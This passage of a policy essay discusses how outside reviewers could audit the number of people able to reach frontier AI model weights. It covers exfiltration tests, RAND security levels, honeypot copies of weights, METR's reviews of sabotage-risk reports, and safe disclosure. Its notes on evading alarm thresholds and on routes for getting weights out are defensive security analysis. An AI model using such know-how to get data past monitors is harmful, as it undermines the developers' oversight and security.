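An outside reviewer can do most of this work by reading records and watching the company's staff run the tests, so she doesn't need to run code on the real model herself. RAND warns that outside auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, which an attacker could use for the next step of an attack. A reviewer who can read the weights adds herself to the count she is checking, along with anyone who takes over her laptop.

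### Testing whether data can get out

If a developer says an output limit stops its job users from taking the weights, the reviewer can measure the limit. She can run a program beside the test model that sends out random data as fast as it can, and record how much arrives. With a limit of 400 KB an hour, no more than 9.6 MB should arrive in a day. She should run the program on several machines at once, because a limit that holds for each machine may not hold for all of them together. Afterwards, she should ask the security team whether anyone noticed the transfers, to test the alarm too.

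This measures only the connections the reviewer knows about. It wouldn't detect a forgotten backup link or someone carrying the model out on a drive. It also wouldn't show whether the limit is low enough, which depends on how far a thief could compress the model. The developer might also have granted exceptions to the limit, so she should ask for a list of the current ones.

RAND recommends broader exercises that could find routes nobody has listed. At SL3, a developer hires a skilled outside team to attack its systems and gives the team employee credentials to test what an insider could do. The team also sees the system's design and code, and can generally get any other access it needs to test other parts of the system. This is the most useful of RAND's exercises for reviewing an access count because it starts from an employee's position.

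At SL4, RAND adds two exercises that test whether someone who has reached the weights could steal them. In one, the developer places software in the protected environment that continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In the other, people start from the server that stores the weights, look for ways to get information out, and close those they find. The people can be more inventive than the software, which can try only the routes its programmers thought of, but they can't work continuously. Neither exercise measures how many people can reach the weights, so a developer could pass both even if its access count was wrong by hundreds.

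The draft SL5 standard also includes exfiltration tests, using a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under that control, each organisation decides how often to run the tests, and Thiergart and colleagues do not set a frequency. A reviewer would therefore want to know when the last test was run and what has changed since, because one new connection could make an old result useless.

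Some developers also set traps. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a badly protected server that no employee has permission to use, and setting an alert for when anyone opens it. But many of its experts thought such traps were ineffective. If nobody opens the fake copy, the reviewer learns little, since an insider who can read the real weights through her own jobs has no reason to look for another copy.

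Even thorough testing can miss an unknown flaw. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned about the contractors with the unauthorised API key only through an outside tip. The route had been open for several weeks by then, although Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. A permission list would not have shown the route, because it came from a flaw. An access count covers the people the developer has given access to, knowingly or not, but has to leave out people who might find an undiscovered flaw.

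### What outside reviewers have examined

Outside reviewers have recently seen a lot of confidential material at frontier developers, but none is known to have published a count of the people who can run code on machines where the weights are loaded. Most public reviews come from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and they mainly concern what the models might do.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the draft both with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, published a separate review of each, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the second. That report included a section on weight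 security, but its main argument was about whether the model would sabotage anything, so a review of that argument doesn't establish how many employees could read the weights.

The methods METR used for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) would suit an access count well. The company answered more than two dozen questions about its February 2026 Risk Report and shared a draft of its own internal review. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on evidence the public couldn't see. A reviewer of access counts could likewise examine names and system records in private, then publish the totals and say which ones she had checked.

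Rival companies have also accepted the same reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. This weakens the argument that an outsider could never see anything as sensitive as an access list, though a company might fairly reply that a model's reasoning is less useful to a thief than details of its security.

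Security audits are more relevant, but they can entirely miss people who have access through running code. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls, and that it held several security certifications that required audits. The ASL-3 standard also called for an audit plan that included checking whether a sample of the company's "defined controls" worked. Suppose the invented developer has defined a control that requires a second person's approval before anyone opens the weight file. An auditor could check every request from the 15 people and find them all in order without ever examining the access of the 400 who launch jobs. A requirement to audit access covers those 400 only if auditors must start from running code, or if the definition of access is broad enough to include it.

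Anthropic could also arrange an outside review of its latest risk report, from August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, thezvi (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, may request a review but had not done so. The report has an appendix on weight security (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*), so a review of the whole document could include the access count if the trust asked for it.

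The independent evaluators Anthropic has committed to embed in the company could check the count better than an occasional visitor could. They could watch it change as teams grow and projects end, and test an account without weeks of notice. But deeper access to models and internal information does not necessarily include the scheduler's records or the list of people who can edit shared libraries. The evaluators' agreement with Anthropic would have to give them access to both and let them publish their findings.

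### What developers could safely publish

Developers have good reasons for keeping some of this secret. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of names to decide whom to recruit, and an attacker could use a list of systems to decide where to start. At SL4, RAND wants developers to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive. Anthropic (2025) said it withheld some passages from its pilot sabotage report because they would have made misuse more likely, and others because they would have revealed commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It asked both METR and an internal team whether the redactions were appropriate, which is a useful check because a company might otherwise withhold whatever embarrasses it.

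These reasons are much weaker for a count by class. An attacker who learns that between 100 and 200 people can run code on a model still doesn't know who they are, and could probably have guessed a similar number from the size of the company. Ranges would also hide small changes, such as one person's departure. If a range would reveal too much about a very small group, the developer could say "fewer than 20". Classifying people by what they can do rather than by team would avoid telling competitors how many interpretability researchers or performance engineers the company employs.

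A hard output cap of 400 KB an hour is safe to publish because it protects the weights just as well if the thief knows the figure. The threshold of an alarm should stay secret, because a thief who knew it could send slightly less and avoid setting off the alarm.

A developer could publish the definition it used, the date of the count, a range for each class, and whether the figures include partner companies' staff and AI agents. After fixing any flaws the reviewer's tests exposed, it could also publish which tests the reviewer ran and whether the systems passed. It would withhold the names, the network layout, the alarm thresholds and the locations of any traps.

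Fear of commercial embarrassment may discourage developers from publishing access counts more than security concerns do. The first company to publish a count of 475 would look careless next to a rival that counted only file permissions and published 15, even if both had the same number of job users. No developer has much reason to publish first unless its rivals agree to use the same definition, or a customer or regulator requires it to.
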